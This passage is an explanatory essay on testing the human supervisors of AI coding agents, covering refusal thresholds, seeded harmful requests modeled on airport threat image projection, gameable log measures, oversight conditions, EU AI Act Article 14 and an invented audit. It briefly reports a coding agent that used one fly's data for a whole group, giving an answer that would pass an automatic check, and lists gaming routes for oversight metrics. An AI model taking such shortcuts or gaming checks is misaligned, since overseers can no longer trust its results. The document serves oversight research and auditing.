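A supervisor with a low d′ needs better information or training. One with a high c may only need to refuse more readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. With the earlier figures of $5 for a wrongful refusal and $2,000 for a wrongful approval, it is:

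β = 199 × 5/2,000 ≈ 0.5

The supervisor should refuse if the evidence is at least half as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. The second supervisor refuses only when the evidence is nearly four times as likely to come from a harmful request, so it refuses far too rarely. If refusals became so common that the agents made little progress, each refusal would cost more than $5 and the best threshold would rise.

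*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI advice have a similar gap, because accuracy and agreement do not show whether an interface has changed how much evidence people want. Spanish police, for example, followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that this agreement could reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgment.

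### Seeded tests

A seeded test places requests known to be harmful among the real ones and counts how many the supervisor stops. The system never runs these requests, even if the supervisor approves them.

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. They typically do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate is too low must have more training. The idea is older than its use in airports. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

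In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. This held only when the tests were hard enough to keep the average catch rate below 90 percent.

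The scores also predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to smuggle past them. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first look at who needs help. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for an individual. Their data followed a standard formula, in which taking k times as many tests changes a reliability of r to:

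kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Reaching 0.8 would therefore take about 170 tests, and 0.9 about 390.

Estimating one supervisor's catch rate is a separate calculation. For a catch rate of p and a margin of error of e, with 95 percent confidence, the number of seeded requests needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

If the catch rate is 50 percent, measuring it with a margin of error of ten percentage points takes a sample of about 96. A margin of five points takes about 384.

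In the running example, 96 real harmful requests would take 40 working days to arrive, and somebody would have to identify them all. An auditor who added about ten seeded requests a day could finish in two weeks. In a smaller test, a supervisor might stop every seeded request, which would make d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number stopped and 1 to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 percent.

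### How seeding changes the supervisor's work

Adding ten harmful requests a day raises their share from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, but *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that they also raise more false alarms. A supervisor may therefore refuse requests more readily during a test, and the measured catch rate would then overstate the rate for the rest of the year. If the tests are permanent, as they are at many airports, this greater readiness to refuse becomes part of the protection.

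Seeded requests also give supervisors feedback they rarely get from real ones. In the running example, they add only a little over six minutes of work a day and raise the mean wait from 80 seconds to 85. A screener who spots a fictional item also has to examine the bag again without it. A coding tool should likewise reveal a test as soon as the supervisor answers, or the supervisor may waste time investigating an agent that did nothing wrong.

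Unrealistic tests can measure the wrong skill. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

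To test supervision of a coding agent, the auditor should plant harmful requests that fit the agent's current task and resemble real incidents, such as a request to upload an engineer's access token. Almost anyone would refuse a command to erase the whole disk, so including it would inflate the catch rate. The auditor should also add harmless requests that look alarming, to measure false alarms on difficult cases.

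### What to log

Ordinary logs can help explain a poor result, but each measure taken from them has both an innocent explanation and a worrying one, and people can game all of them.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | Leave the request open before clicking |
| Time in queue | Too few supervisors, or bursts of requests | Approve without reading, which shortens the queue |
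| Refusals by type | Kinds of harm that the supervisor overlooks | Refuse a few harmless requests of each type |
| Outcomes of overrides | Whether the supervisor's exceptions improve on the rule | Override only in easy cases, or leave failures out of the log |
| Catch rate on seeded requests | Whether the supervisor stops known harm | Learn what the tests look like, or refuse everything |

The auditor should consider the measures together, because a short queue is a good sign only if decision times and the catch rate are also adequate. Someone other than the supervisor should choose which overrides to follow up, and should include refusals, whose consequences are harder to see.

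### What a supervisor needs

A low catch rate does not prove that the supervisor is careless. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Under this framework, a person can monitor a system only if the relevant information is available and they can notice and interpret it. To intervene, they also need authority, skill, awareness of the situation, willingness, and an action that is feasible in the time available. The EDPS paper describes several cases in which one of these was missing:

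| Need | Question for an auditor | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the supervisor refuse without a manager's permission? | Polish employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some managers discouraged or prohibited it |
| Skill | Can they explain what a harmful request would do? | Judges and police in the Basque Country reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that assesses the risk of partner violence |
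| Awareness | Do they know the agent's task and what it has already changed? | The safety operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was not watching the road |
| Willingness | Would refusing hurt their pay or standing? | Australian officials issued welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |
| Feasible action | Can they stop the action before the harm is permanent? | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |

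Willingness may be the hardest to provide. The EDPS paper also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who received recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the discriminatory ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives a similar list: access to relevant information, power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. It recommends measuring how often people detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and what happens in the long term.

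Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These trials tested whether people could use the framework to describe an oversight arrangement, not whether it helped supervisors catch more errors. A company could complete the template and still have a supervisor who misses most harmful requests.

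### A correct answer from the wrong method

Checking outcomes can also miss errors. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers were testing how well coding agents performed ordinary scientific tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly, then average those across the group.

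Instead, the agent used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed an automatic check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

An audit of results alone would count approving this work as correct, even though the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer on another group of flies. Some seeded tests should therefore contain a plausible result from an unacceptable method, with enough of the agent's steps visible for a careful supervisor to notice the problem.

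The laboratory also debated how much help to give the agents. Detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the task, and a good score would then be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Tests of supervisors have the same problem if the test request contains an unusual warning that real harmful requests would lack.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They found that developers tend to focus on intervention, for instance by adding approval prompts, and neglect knowledge and observation. Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory, whose researchers examined agents' work after it was finished. It shows how errors can escape review even without time pressure, but not how often a hurried supervisor would miss them.

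### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 of the 2024 Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

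- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

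Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, these obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Article 14 probably would not cover the supervisor in the running example unless the agents were part of a high-risk system.

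Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision, so a supervisor with only seconds is not automatically in breach. Airport screeners also decide within seconds, and those at the airport studied by Riz à Porta and colleagues caught 88 percent of seeded threats, although some of the threat images were unrealistic. Screeners have specialised training and look for known kinds of object. The EU limits them to 20 minutes of continuous screening, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

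A supervisor with a few seconds may be able to press a stop button but can seldom interpret an unfamiliar output. Such brief supervision could plausibly satisfy Article 14 if the cases were familiar, the display made the danger easy to see, and the system defaulted to a safe action when the supervisor was unsure. It would be hard to defend if each case required reading a long log or if tests showed the supervisor missed most errors. This is an interpretation of the article, not a legal ruling.

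Whether supervision is judged to work could depend on how compliance is checked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. A checklist might ask whether there is a stop button and whether the supervisor has been trained. It is cheap, but a company could pass without its supervisor stopping any harm. An experiment would measure whether supervisors detect and correct errors, but it takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system.

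The three researchers suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. When supervisors have only seconds per case, a seeded test seems worthwhile even if the checklist looks good, because the main doubt is whether they can do the job at that speed.

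### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. If people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to supervise it creates an illusion of control. Organisations can justify using a flawed system by pointing to the human supervisor, who may also take the blame for the designers' decisions when something goes wrong.

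According to the EDPS paper, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its providers relied on doctors to notice. Many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

One reply is that legal requirements for oversight are not meant to excuse a bad system. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management, have been applied. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies more constructively by setting out the conditions under which a person can reduce risk. An organisation can then check for those conditions instead of assuming that anyone with a stop button can provide effective oversight.

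Another reply is to design institutions on the assumption that supervisors will fail. The EDPS paper summarises a proposal of this kind by the legal scholar Johann Laux. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish test results. People affected by a decision could challenge it in court.

These replies show that oversight can be useful, but they don't justify relying on a supervisor nobody has tested. Green's objection is strongest when a company cites its supervisor as a reason to deploy a system but has no evidence that the supervisor catches errors. The company should be able to show how much harm would occur with and without the supervisor. If the two figures are nearly the same, the system has to be safe enough to run unsupervised.

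### An audit of the running example

Suppose an auditor tests the supervisor of ten coding agents for ten working days. The company decides in advance that the supervisor should catch at least half of harmful requests. The auditor seeds the 4,800 ordinary requests with 96 harmful ones, spread evenly over the day. The results below are invented.

The supervisor approves 97 percent of requests and stops 24 of the seeded ones, a catch rate of 25 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 17 to 35 percent, so the supervisor clearly fails the test. The auditor also rechecks the 101 ordinary requests that the supervisor refused and finds that 95 were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent.

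The details suggest what has gone wrong:

| Measure | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded requests stopped in the morning | 17 of 48 | Attention declines during the day |
| Seeded requests stopped in the afternoon | 7 of 48 | |
| Seeded deletions stopped | 18 of 32 | The supervisor recognises dangerous deletions |
| Seeded uploads stopped | 4 of 32 | They often overlook leaks of data |
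| Seeded changes to access rights stopped | 2 of 32 | They may not understand these requests |
| Average decision time | 8 seconds | They seldom take the 40 seconds needed for a careful look |
| Average time in queue | About 1 second | The queue is short because the reviews are |

The supervisor's d′ of 1.38 means they have some ability to recognise harm, but their c of 1.36 means they refuse only on strong evidence. If they lowered c to 0.5 with the same d′, they would catch about 57 percent of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 12 percent of harmless ones. That would prevent about $1,560 more damage a day, while the extra wrongful refusals would cost about $230.

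The auditor then asks about the supervisor's working conditions. The supervisor has the authority to refuse, and a refusal takes effect before the action runs. But the supervisor lacks awareness, because the prompt does not show the agent's task or where an upload will go. The supervisor also lacks skill, because nobody has explained the access rights, and lacks a good reason to refuse, because the company pays a bonus for completed tasks.

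The company still has a reason to keep the supervisor. Stopping a quarter of harmful requests prevents $1,200 of damage a day, while the reviews and wrongful refusals cost about $240. But the company can't rely on the supervisor as its main protection, because three out of four harmful requests get through.

The company could end the bonus, improve the prompt, train the supervisor on uploads and access rights, and use the automatic check described earlier to reduce the requests the supervisor reviews to about 26 a day. It should then insert new seeded requests before the check, so that the test covers both the check and the supervisor. If the check flags 90 percent of harmful requests and the supervisor stops 60 percent of those, the combined catch rate is only 54 percent.

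The second test would have to be slower, because ten seeded requests a day would now raise the harmful share of what the supervisor sees from one in 12 to about one in three. That could make them much more alert than usual. With one flagged test a day, the share would be about one in nine, but reaching 96 tests would take 96 working days. The company could get an early indication after a month. If the supervisor stopped 15 of the first 20 tests, their true catch rate on flagged requests would probably be between 53 and 89 percent.
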